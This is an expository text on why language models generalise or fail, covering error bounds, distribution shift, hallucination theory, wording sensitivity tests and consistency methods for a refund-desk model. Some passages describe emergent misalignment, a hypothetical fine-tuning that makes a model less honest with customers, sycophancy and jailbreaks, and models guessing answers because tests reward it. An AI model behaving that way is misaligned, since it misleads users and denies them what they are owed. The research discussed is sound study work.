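Since nobody can trace these effects for every future request, most theory deals with averages. The generalisation gap is the model's average error on new inputs from the same source as the training examples, minus its average error on the training examples. If a model gets 1% of its training requests wrong and 3% of new ones, the gap is two percentage points. A small gap doesn't mean the model is accurate, because a model that gets half the requests in each set wrong has no gap.

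Suppose a file of C bits can describe the whole model, in a format chosen before anyone looked at the training data. Suppose also that the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as future requests. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in error rates is no larger than

√((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The reasoning is like that for an opinion poll. If someone picks a model before seeing the n examples, the chance that its error rate on them is more than ε below its error rate on new inputs is at most exp(−2nε²). But training picks the model after seeing the examples, and it may pick one that fits them by luck. A file of C bits can hold at most 2^C different models, so the chance that any of them has a gap larger than ε is at most 2^C × exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

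For a model of one billion bits (125 megabytes) trained on ten billion examples, with δ at 1%, the second term under the root is negligible and the gap is at most √(0.693 × 10⁹ / (2 × 10¹⁰)), or about 0.19. A model with 1% error in training would have at most about 20% error on new inputs. Halving this bound would take four times as many examples.

With the same number of examples, the limit for a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights is 1.97, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

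A shop with only 5,000 past decisions would need a model that fits into about 138 bits, roughly 17 typed characters, to guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points with δ again at 1%. A short rule about dates might fit, but a language model would not, and neither would the changes that fine-tuning usually makes to one. The shop will get a much tighter limit by testing the finished model on fresh requests.

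### Bounds for real language models

Researchers call a bound on a model's error on new inputs vacuous if it is no better than the error from random guessing. For years, bounds for large language models were all vacuous because the models were so large. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues produced the first non-vacuous ones in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) by training versions of GPT-2 in which a short list of numbers determined all the weights. The researchers counted whole documents as the independent examples, because tokens in the same document depend on each other.

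For a compressed language model with 124 million weights, researchers could guarantee that its top choice for the next token would be wrong at most 96.41% of the time. This guarantee is weak, but random guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time, so the model must have learned something that carries over to new documents. For a GPT-2 model trained in the usual way, the limit was 100%. Yet that model predicted new text far better than the compressed one, which often produced ungrammatical sentences. The limit is therefore a poor guide to which of two models is better in practice.

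*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents, which gives far more examples, and uses a method that allows for dependence between tokens. It obtains non-vacuous generalization bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which writes good text and was compressed only by rounding its weights.

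These bounds only cover how well the model would predict if someone drew the next token again after the same contexts from the training text. Lotfi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not extend to different contexts, so it does not cover a new refund request. They argue that the bounds are still informative because many tokens can follow most contexts. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is good evidence that the quantity is worth studying, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to new requests.

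They also found weaker guarantees for the chat versions of LLaMA models than for the originals. The bound measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and fine-tuning for conversation had made the models worse at this, though a customer might still prefer the chat version.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues tightened the token-based bounds and found that they improve as models grow, provided the training data grows in proportion. They tested this on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights and publicly available training data. In a typical case, they bounded the gap at about 1.8 nats per token, compared with a training loss of about 2 nats.

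A nat is a unit of prediction error. At a loss of 2 nats, the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of 13.5%. Adding 1.8 nats lowers this to 2.2%, compared with 0.002% for random guessing among 50,000 tokens. The bound is therefore informative but loose, since the actual gap tends to be very small when a model sees its training data only once or a few times.

Even a very tight bound of this kind would be hard to use at a refund desk, because it limits errors in predicting the next token, and many of those errors change only the wording of the reply.

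It also limits only the average error. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from someone returning boots for a relative who has died. If the model gets every such request wrong, its average error rises by at most 0.001 percentage points, and no realistic limit on the average would rule that out.

### When the requests change

These bounds assume that future requests come from the same source as the training examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of input a system was trained or tested on and the kinds it receives in use.

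Suppose the shop measures an error rate of 2% on familiar requests. It then starts selling sofas, which neither the training examples nor the tests covered, and 10% of requests are now about them. If the error rate on familiar requests stays at 2%, they contribute 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8 percentage points, to the overall rate. The sofa requests can add between 0 and 10 points, so the overall error rate can be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. With 10,000 requests a month, that is between 180 and 1,180 wrong answers.

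The upper figure requires the model to get every sofa request wrong, which is unlikely if the same policy applies to sofas and boots. But the shop can't rule that out from the 2% figure. It has to test the model on some sofa requests, or send sofa requests to staff until it does.

The error rate can also rise without any new kind of request. Suppose the model gets 1% of shoe requests and 20% of gift card requests wrong, and gift card requests make up 5% of traffic. The overall error rate is then 1.95%. In January, when people return Christmas presents, gift card requests might make up 30% of traffic, which would raise the error rate to 6.7%. The shop can predict this rise only if it has measured the error rate for each type of request separately.

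A small change to a familiar question can cause a shift too. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in training data and may lead some models to a wrong answer. A refund request that looks routine but contains one unusual fact can have the same problem.

### Models that pass the same test and then disagree

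Two models can have the same test results and still behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data. Those test results don't show which of the models will work best in use.

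Suppose that, in last year's data, everyone who asked for a refund within 30 days attached a receipt, and everyone who asked later had lost theirs. One model learns to rely on the date and another on whether there is a receipt.

| Request | Model that uses the date | Model that uses the receipt | In last year's data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12, with receipt | Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Day 45, no receipt | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
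| Day 12, no receipt | Approve | Refuse | No |
| Day 45, with receipt | Refuse | Approve | No |

Both models score 100% on any test drawn from last year's data. Which one the shop gets may depend on the random starting weights or the order of the training examples. To tell them apart, someone has to think of testing a late request that comes with a receipt.

There are always many ways to fit a set of examples. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a neural network is flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly and still get the test data wrong. It can even fit random labels, which have no pattern to learn. So a good fit to the training examples can't explain why models do well on new ones.

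Ren finds that models learn simpler and more structured patterns faster, which seems to be part of the explanation. This makes sense because a thousand examples that follow the same pattern each push the weights in a similar direction, while few other examples reinforce an odd exception. The preference for simple patterns is useful when the correct rule is simple, but it doesn't help the shop here. Checking for a receipt is at least as simple as counting days, so the model might well learn the wrong rule.

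### Facts that follow no pattern

Unlike a returns policy, some facts, such as people's birthdays, have no pattern to learn, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next one.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that errors like this are to be expected from a model trained only to predict text, and that the minimum error rate rises with the number of facts that appear only once in its training data.

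The argument relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If someone collects 100 statements about birthdays, and 20 of them concern people who appear only once in the collection, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next statement will be about someone who isn't in the collection.

In text, a date usually follows a question about a birthday, so a model that imitates text gives a date even for a person it has never read about. That date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

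The precise result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. d measures how poorly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from how often things occur in the text.

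For birthdays, w is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and d is zero, the minimum is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90 and the result is negative, so the proof can't set a minimum. This doesn't mean that a model with less data makes fewer mistakes.

The proof assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to each other, that users ask about the same mix of facts that appears in the training data, and that the training data contains no errors. Real training data does contain errors, so it would probably lead to more mistakes.

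An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that version becomes vacuous when the training data is large enough relative to the number of possible statements outside it, but that an extra assumption about the probability of those statements avoids the problem.

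The theorem's most important condition is calibration, because a model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a program would imitate ordinary text poorly, but a shop doesn't need its refund model to imitate it. The theorem therefore applies to models straight after the first stage of training. Later stages can teach a model to decline, so the theorem doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable.

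Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to teach models to say "I don't know", because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for that answer. On such a test, even a random guess at someone's birthday has a better expected score than declining to answer.

They propose telling the model how confident it has to be before it answers. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should decline. If it is 95% sure, it would gain half a point on average.

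If the model declines to answer, the customer still lacks the information, so the shop should avoid relying on the model's memory for facts like order numbers and purchase dates. These follow no pattern that a model could learn, but the shop has them on record and can put them in the model's context.

Some factual errors are on questions that a model could work out. Counting follows a rule, so a better model can solve a counting problem it has never seen, though it can't work out a birthday. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it replies, spelled out the word and got it right.

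### Where learning carries over, and where it carries too far

Despite these limits, current models get many new requests right. In tests described earlier, one model solved about 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, and three agents completed about 80% of their tasks. Neither result is clear evidence that models generalise to new inputs, because the problems and tasks are public and some of the answers may have been in the training data.

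Compressing a model is another way to separate memory from generalisation. As Lotfi and colleagues compressed models more heavily, the models' recall of memorised facts declined faster than their ability to recognise structured patterns. If the models had only stored their training text, we would expect both abilities to decline together.

Developers can also look for signs of memorisation during training. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, Kang et al. (2025) measure pre-memorisation train accuracy, which is how well a model answers its training problems before it starts to reproduce the solutions it was shown. This accuracy is linked to performance on new problems, and for individual examples it helps to predict whether the model will still answer correctly when the question is changed.

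When Kang et al. prioritized examples with low scores on this measure, training used data 1.5 to 2 times more efficiently. Users of a hosted model can't calculate the measure because it requires access to the training process.

Sometimes a model learns more from its examples than anyone intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws also led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as ones about marriage. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

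In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training worsened answers to a broad range of questions, some much more than others. They compared the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt, before and after this training. The changes for the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those for the test questions. This fits the idea that a model can process inputs similarly even when they seem unrelated to a person.

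The original model's activations (its internal numbers) on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, also helped to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. This could eventually help developers choose what to test, though they would need access to those activations.

Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules for one of the narrow tasks, but found no convincing case in which the model learned the task equally well with less harm elsewhere. They tried only a limited number of schedules, so one that works may still exist, but changing the schedule doesn't look like an easy fix.

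A shop might fine-tune its model on a few hundred conversations in which staff talked customers out of valid refunds. Testing only refund requests would then be unwise, because the model may also have become less honest about delivery dates or product safety. The damage can be uneven, so a handful of questions on other subjects could easily miss it.

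## Testing whether rewording or added context changes the answer

Two customers can ask for the same refund in different words, and one may add a story about a birthday or continue an earlier chat. The shop can test whether such differences change the model's decision. It must check that each new version of a request still means the same thing, and then separate the effect of the wording from the variation that occurs even when the request is identical.

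### Writing the variants

The shop starts with requests that staff have already decided, and writes five to ten versions of each. Real customers' messages are the best source of phrasing. Researchers usually have a language model write the versions, which is cheaper. But Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Brittlebench* that a model's rewrites may be easier to answer because they standardise the language.

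A rewrite can also change the meaning. "I haven't worn them" might become "I've hardly worn them", which calls for a different decision. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, used a program to reject rewrites that were empty, unchanged or much shorter than the original. These checks didn't test meaning, and some of the accepted rewrites added or left out information. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had other models judge whether each version was equivalent. Human annotators agreed with the outcome on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs.

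Romanou and colleagues require that a changed prompt keep the same correct answer and all necessary information. This isn't enough for requests with no single correct answer. *When Stability Fails* (2026) compares two prompts that ask a model to rank the same genes, one emphasising statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. For some models the two lists barely overlapped, even when repeated runs of each prompt gave very stable lists. A biologist might want different lists for these two prompts, so part of the change may be correct.

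The shop should also include some versions that *do* change the meaning. A model that approves every request would otherwise pass the test perfectly.

### Separating chance from wording

The shop sends each version several times, say five. It then checks how often the decisions differ between two replies to the same wording, and between two replies to different wordings of the same request. Suppose they differ in 8% of the same-wording pairs and 11% of the different-wording pairs. Rewording then adds about 3 percentage points to the 8% disagreement that occurs without it.

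The subtraction has an exact meaning when there are only two possible decisions. If the model approves a request with probability p₁ under one wording and p₂ under another, the extra disagreement is

[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] − [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] = (p₁ − p₂)²

The first bracket is the disagreement between wordings, and the second is the average disagreement within each wording. An average excess of 3 points could mean that 3% of requests switch from certain approval to certain refusal, or that the chance of approval differs by about 17 points on every request, since 0.17² is about 0.03. The results for individual requests show which is happening.

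A test with 200 requests and one pair of each kind per request is too small to measure an excess of 3 points, because chance alone could easily produce it. With 2,000 requests, the same excess would be about three standard errors from zero. Adding requests helps more than adding wordings of the same requests, because variants of one request tend to succeed or fail together.

Faghih and colleagues ran this comparison on four models and three sets of questions, with seven wordings per question and five runs per wording at temperature 0.7. They compared only whether answers were correct, so two different wrong answers counted as agreement. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, answers disagreed more often across wordings than across repeated runs. The gap was large for Qwen-3 8B on the factual questions in TruthfulQA, with disagreement rates of 17.2% across wordings and 6.6%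 across repeated runs.

A tester who runs each wording only once could mistake chance variation for an effect of the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variation in output to chance within one model. Too much randomness can also hide an effect. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' answers, subtracts chance disagreement in a similar way and finds that the measured effect of wording shrinks when repeated runs agree less. If the answers to each wording are close to a coin toss, p₁ and p₂ are both near 0.5, and their difference is small.

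Rewording is also a useful baseline for testing other changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, which changed 14.9% of the model's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone isn't evidence of gender bias. The same method did reveal clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. A shop that tests whether customers' names affect refunds should make the same comparison and also check the direction of the changes. If swapping names and rewording each change 5% of decisions, but all the changes from swapping names go against women, the shop has a serious problem.

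### Reporting the results

The average share of correct answers across wordings is the chance that a customer gets the right decision with an arbitrary wording. As with repeated runs, the shop should also report the spread across requests. Suppose 85 of 100 requests get the right decision in all five wordings, ten get it in three of the five, and five never get it. The average is 91%, but only 85% of requests get the right decision in every wording tested.

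Faghih and colleagues found four models whose accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by at most 2.8 points, but the share of problems they solved in every wording differed by up to 11.1 points. On TruthfulQA, the typical model answered 55% of questions correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others. The figure was 20% to 24% for mathematics problems and for calls to other programs.

The share of requests that a model answers correctly in every wording can be compared only between tests with the same number of wordings. Faghih and colleagues solve this by calculating the chance that the model answers correctly in all of k wordings drawn at random from the m tested. If it answered correctly in c of the m wordings, this chance is C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For a request answered correctly in six of eight wordings, the chance that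 five randomly chosen wordings all get correct answers is 6/56, or 11%.

### Comparing answers by meaning

A common way to compare replies that the shop can't reduce to a label is mutual entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers mean the same if each entails the other. "We will refund $80 to your card" entails "We will refund $80", but the second doesn't entail the first, because the shop might pay in cash. The shop has to decide whether that difference matters.

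A second language model usually acts as the judge. It needs the questions as well as the answers, because "Yes" in reply to "Can I still return these?" means the same as "No" in reply to "Is it too late to return these?"

The judge can make mistakes too. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that renumbering the levels of a rating scale, without changing their descriptions, changed the ratings by more than the threshold for ordinary variation between runs in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. *JudgeSense* reports that rewording the judge's instructions reduced its agreement with itself on all four tasks tested. No known phrasing fixes this. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined six features of judges' prompts, and none consistently made different judges agree more.

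If the judge wrongly marks 2% of matching answers as different, a perfectly consistent model will appear inconsistent 2% of the time. Subtracting the disagreement rate between repeated runs of the same question removes this error only if the error is equally common when comparing answers to the original and reworded questions. It may be more common there, because a reworded question often gets a differently worded answer, which gives the judge more chances to go wrong. Staff should therefore label a sample of answer pairs from both comparisons themselves and check their labels against the judge's.

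### The kinds of change to test

Romanou and colleagues changed six sets of multiple-choice questions in many ways. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost on average. A minus sign marks a gain.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentence structure, same meaning | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.60 | −1.78 |
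| Five quotation marks at each end | 1.87 | 0.77 | 16.47 | 21.61 |
| Typing errors in about half the words | 4.28 | 9.32 | 8.50 | 9.32 |
| Extra spaces at random points | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.23 | 9.42 |
| An added emotional phrase | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.01 | 2.53 |

Rewording the questions barely changed the average score for most models. GPT-5 was the exception, but it ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Navarro Carranza found drops of 6 to 10 points for two small models on school science questions, although faulty rewrites may explain part of the decline.

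Formatting had little effect on the two commercial models but a large effect on some small models. At a refund desk, most of the formatting comes from the shop's template, so the shop can test a few templates and keep one.

Typing errors lowered every model's score in the table, but few customers misspell half their words. In a separate test of two larger open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of errors rose, so the shop should test with about as many errors as its customers make. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned before answering, its average loss from word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Models sometimes copied the errors into code they wrote. In a test that split words in the prompt, one reply used "numbe r" as a variable name, which stopped the program from running.

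The *Brittlebench* tests did not cover the order of options. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models favoured particular option letters, such as "A". If the shop's instructions list "approve", "refuse" and "ask staff", the shop can test all six possible orders.

Janeiro and colleagues gave four large open models the same questions in English and Spanish. On a set of harder school science questions, the models scored 3.0 to 7.3 points higher in English. A shop with Spanish-speaking customers should have a bilingual employee translate its test requests, then compare the model's decisions on each request in the two languages.

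Irrelevant text can be hard to define. For example, a sentence about a birthday shouldn't affect a refund, unless the policy gives people longer to return gifts. The emotional phrases in the table lowered GPT-5's score by about 4 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by less than 1.

There is less evidence on how earlier conversation affects answers. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) measures how much worse the answers of models that handle both images and text get in a conversation. With a different judge and different scoring rules, the loss was smaller but remained for all three models tested. The shop can send the same question in a new conversation and again after a chat about another order, which shouldn't change the decision. The decision should change if the customer said earlier that they had worn the boots on a hike.

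### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Early tests found that a model's scores could depend heavily on how the prompt was written. Janeiro and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Sclar and colleagues in which superficial formatting choices changed scores by up to 76 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model also from 2023.

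Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring caused much of this variation. Many tests calculated the probability the model gave each option and counted the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write an answer. Other tests accepted only an exact string, so they rejected correct answers that were worded differently. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that changed the instructions and answer format but not the question. On school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and another model judged them, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

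A language model judge isn't essential for this. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly steady results.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. They conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which seems too generous because the other 27% of questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On the hardest science questions, that share was 48%. A single differing result among the 12 is enough to put a question in this group, and without repeated runs, some of the differences may be due to chance.

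The models in *Brittlebench* wrote out their answers, so the results can't come from the probability method. But a reply counted only if it put the chosen option inside a required tag. With added quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.87%, and only 10.67% when the prompt also included example questions. Random guessing would score higher than 10.67%, so many replies probably contained no readable answer. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, seems to come from this model. If a program at the refund desk reads the decision from a tag, a missing tag is still a failure, but it is easier to detect than a wrong decision.

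Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in correctness occurs between versions of the same question. The share is over 25% for the commercial models, but this doesn't mean that a quarter of their answers change. A model would have a share of 25% if it got 80% of questions right in every version, 8% wrong in every version, and 12% right in half the versions. The researchers ran each version only once, so the shares they report include chance variation and are upper limits on the effect of the prompt.

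Janeiro and colleagues approach the problem from the other side by varying the wording of the *answers*. They trained one set of small models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so that both had access to the same knowledge. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the English models scored 2.7 to 3.8 points higher under the probability method. Their alternative, ParaEval, writes several versions of every option and gives option i the score

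sᵢ = maxⱼ log P(aᵢⱼ | q)

Here aᵢⱼ is version j of option i, and q is the question. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. This method reduced the gap to about half a point. But for the four large models tested in both languages, it removed only 14% to 32% of the gap, so most of the gap either had another cause or would take more paraphrases to remove.

Some of the paraphrases may also help the model. One question asked how to identify a mineral, and the correct option was to drag its edge across a tile. The model chose this option only after ParaEval added the paraphrase "Streak test". That shows the model associates the term with identifying minerals, but not that it can identify what the test involves.

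ParaEval is designed to measure whether a model can answer a factual question correctly in at least one wording. A refund desk needs a model that answers correctly however the customer phrases the question, because a customer doesn't benefit from a better phrasing they didn't use.

Most of these findings are compatible. Hua et al. and Janeiro et al. both show that scoring answers by exact string match can create differences that have little to do with the model's knowledge. When models write out their answers, clean rewording of the question usually has a small effect on average accuracy, while heavy typing errors lower it by several points. Individual answers can change even when the average doesn't.

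GPT-5's loss of 5.66 points from rewording alone is harder to reconcile with the much steadier averages that Hua and colleagues found, although they changed the instructions instead of the questions and didn't test GPT-5. Running each wording several times, with GPT-5 at its normal level of reasoning, would show how much of the loss is due to chance or the reduced reasoning.

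## Getting steadier answers to similar requests

A repeatable server or a store of saved answers helps only when a customer's request is worded exactly as before. To get the same decision on similar requests, the shop has to change what the model reads, how much it has to decide, or the model itself. Revising the prompt takes the least effort, about an afternoon, and retraining takes the most, so it makes sense to start with the prompt.

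### Instructions and examples

Many unsteady decisions come from gaps in the policy, such as whether boots tried on indoors count as unworn. Adding "Boots tried on indoors count as unworn" to the instructions removes that doubt. The shop can find such gaps by checking which test requests got mixed decisions, then ask staff to settle each one.

Asking for consistency in general terms works much less well. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, tried three system prompts for summarising customer feedback as a list of themes. One prompt asked for standard labels, stable boundaries between themes, no overlaps and a fixed way of breaking ties. It gave the steadiest results of the three, but the average difference between two runs was still 0.803 on a scale from 0 (the same themes) to 1 (no themes in common). Each run starts with no record of the last one, so telling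 the model to use standard labels doesn't help much unless the prompt lists them.

Examples are useful where a rule is hard to put into words. The shop might include one request about boots with a faint crease from trying them on, which staff approved, and one about boots with a scuffed sole, which staff refused. But the model may copy the wrong feature of the examples. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) lists several kinds of hint that models often follow even when the hint points to a wrong answer, and one kind is a set of examples all labelled with the same option. If every example ends in approval, the model may approve too many requests. The shop should include refusals too, and test the prompt on requests that aren't among the examples.

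### Fixed categories and output formats

If the model can reply only "approve", "refuse" or "ask staff", its answers can vary less. The third option matters because the model would otherwise have to approve or refuse every unusual request.

Bagal and colleagues' main experiment is the best evidence for fixed categories, although it tests more than that. They used real customer support feedback from one company and asked for the top reasons customers gave feedback, their main problems, and the features they wanted most. They compared three designs, running each question ten times:

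- In direct generation, the model read all 1,000 records in one call and made up its own themes.
- In the staged workflow, ten calls each summarised 100 records, and an eleventh combined the summaries.
- The third design was a production system that had sorted the records into stored themes before anyone asked a question. The model looked up those themes and wrote the answer from them.

All three used Claude Opus 4.8. To compare two runs, the researchers paired up themes whose names had similar sentence embeddings, allowing each theme at most one partner. They then calculated what they call theme churn:

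churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

Here K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two lists, and M is the number of matched pairs. If two runs each list five themes and three of them match, churn is 1 − 6/10, or 0.4. For each matched theme, the researchers also took the difference between the two reported record counts and divided it by the larger count. Counts of 80 and 100 complaints would give 0.2.

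| Design | Theme churn | Difference in counts for matched themes | Valid answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 0.765 | 0.244 | 30 |
| Staged workflow | 0.841 | 0.247 | 28 |
| Stored categories | 0.104 | 0.000 | 28 |

With lists of five themes, a churn of 0.765 means that a little over one theme matches on average, compared with about four and a half at 0.104. A manager who used direct generation for a monthly report could easily mistake the churn for a change in customers' complaints.

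The churn figures depend on how similar two names must be to count as a match. In a separate test of direct generation with Claude Fable 5 on 100 records, churn was 0.357 under the loosest matching rule and 0.812 under the strictest. The stored categories were steadier under every rule.

The identical counts are less impressive than they look, because the system had already assigned the records to themes and the model only had to look up the totals. No design gave the model a fixed list of themes and had it sort the records afresh on each run, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the list and how much from the stored assignments. The production system also had its own prompt, while the other two designs used the consistency prompt described above.

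Bagal and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that rebuilding the categories could bring the variation back. A fixed list also has no place for new problems, so the shop needs an "other" category and someone to read what ends up there.

Models can also fail to follow the required output format. When the researchers gave 5,000 records at once to Claude Fable 5, six of its 15 answers did. Four had text where the program expected a list, and two were empty. A program that reads decisions from the model's output has to detect such replies and either try again or send the request to staff.

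### Rules and sums in ordinary code

A refund decision often has several steps. The model might have to find the purchase date, count the days, judge the condition of the boots and work out the amount. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 89% of the time.

Ordinary code can do most of these steps, taking the purchase date from the order record. If a customer returns two $40 items bought at a 15% discount, a program always calculates $68. The model then only has to judge the boots' condition from the customer's message, which raises the success rate in this example to 97%.

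The decision also no longer depends on most of the customer's wording. If the program takes the date from the order record, it calculates the same number of days whether the customer writes "I bought these ages ago" or "I got these quite recently."

The model can still misread the one fact it has to supply. It should be able to answer "not stated", because otherwise it may guess when a customer hasn't mentioned the condition of the boots. The code can also be wrong. If the policy counts 30 days from delivery but the program counts from purchase, every customer with a slow delivery loses a few days. The program repeats that mistake consistently, but staff can find it by testing requests close to the limit, and one correction fixes it for everyone.

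Code is poorly suited to rules that require judgment, such as an exception for customers in "exceptional circumstances". A programmer who tries to list every such circumstance will miss some, so requests for such an exception should go to a person.

### Voting over several samples

If the model still has to make a decision, the shop can have it reason through the request several times and use the most common final answer. Bagal and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, note that this is a common way to improve reasoning.

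Suppose the model approves a request on 70% of runs. With five independent runs, approval wins if it comes up three, four or five times:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

So approval wins about 84% of votes. Two single runs agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and two voted results agree 73% of the time (0.837² + 0.163²).

| More likely decision, share of single runs | Share of five-run votes it wins | Two single runs agree | Two votes agree |
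|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 51% | 52% |
| 70% | 84% | 58% | 73% |
| 90% | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 91% | 99.8% |

Voting works best when the model is already fairly steady. If the model makes the same decision on 95% of runs, two identical cases get different decisions 9.5% of the time. Taking the majority of five runs cuts that to 0.2%, well below the earlier example target of 1%. If the model makes the same decision on only 70% of runs, meeting that target would take about 40 runs per request. Voting barely helps when the model's decisions are split almost evenly.

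If the 70% decision is wrong, voting makes things worse. The customer gets the wrong answer 84% of the time instead of 70%.

Voting can also make the model's decisions more sensitive to wording. Suppose it approves a request 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under another. Single replies to the two wordings disagree 58% of the time, but votes of five replies each disagree 73% of the time, because voting makes the more likely decision under each wording even more likely. The shop can avoid this by having a model rewrite each customer's message in five ways and voting across those versions. This works only if the rewrites keep every relevant fact and don't stay too close to the customer's phrasing.

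Five runs cost about five times as much as one, and they need a temperature above zero. Because the five letters will be worded differently, the shop has to take the majority vote on the decision in each letter rather than on the full text. It can then send the customer one of the letters with the winning decision.

The shop could also use close votes, by accepting only results of 5–0 or 4–1 and sending the rest to staff. At 95%, about 2% of such requests would go to staff. At 70%, 44% would, but the less likely decision would reach only 3% of customers instead of 30%.

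### Training a model to ignore a hint

The remaining methods change the model's weights, so only people who can fine-tune the model can use them. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the original. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested it on sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is agreeing with users when they are wrong, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it would normally refuse, for example by asking it to play a character.

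The simpler version, bias-augmented consistency training, has four steps:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question.
2. Make an altered copy, for example by adding that the user prefers a particular wrong answer.
3. Have the current model answer the clean prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model to give that same answer to the altered prompt.

The current model writes the target answers, so people don't have to, and the answers are as good as it can make them. Their quality can greatly affect accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

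The other version, activation consistency training, compares the model's internal numbers instead of its answers. It minimises

average of |h(altered) − h₀(clean)|²

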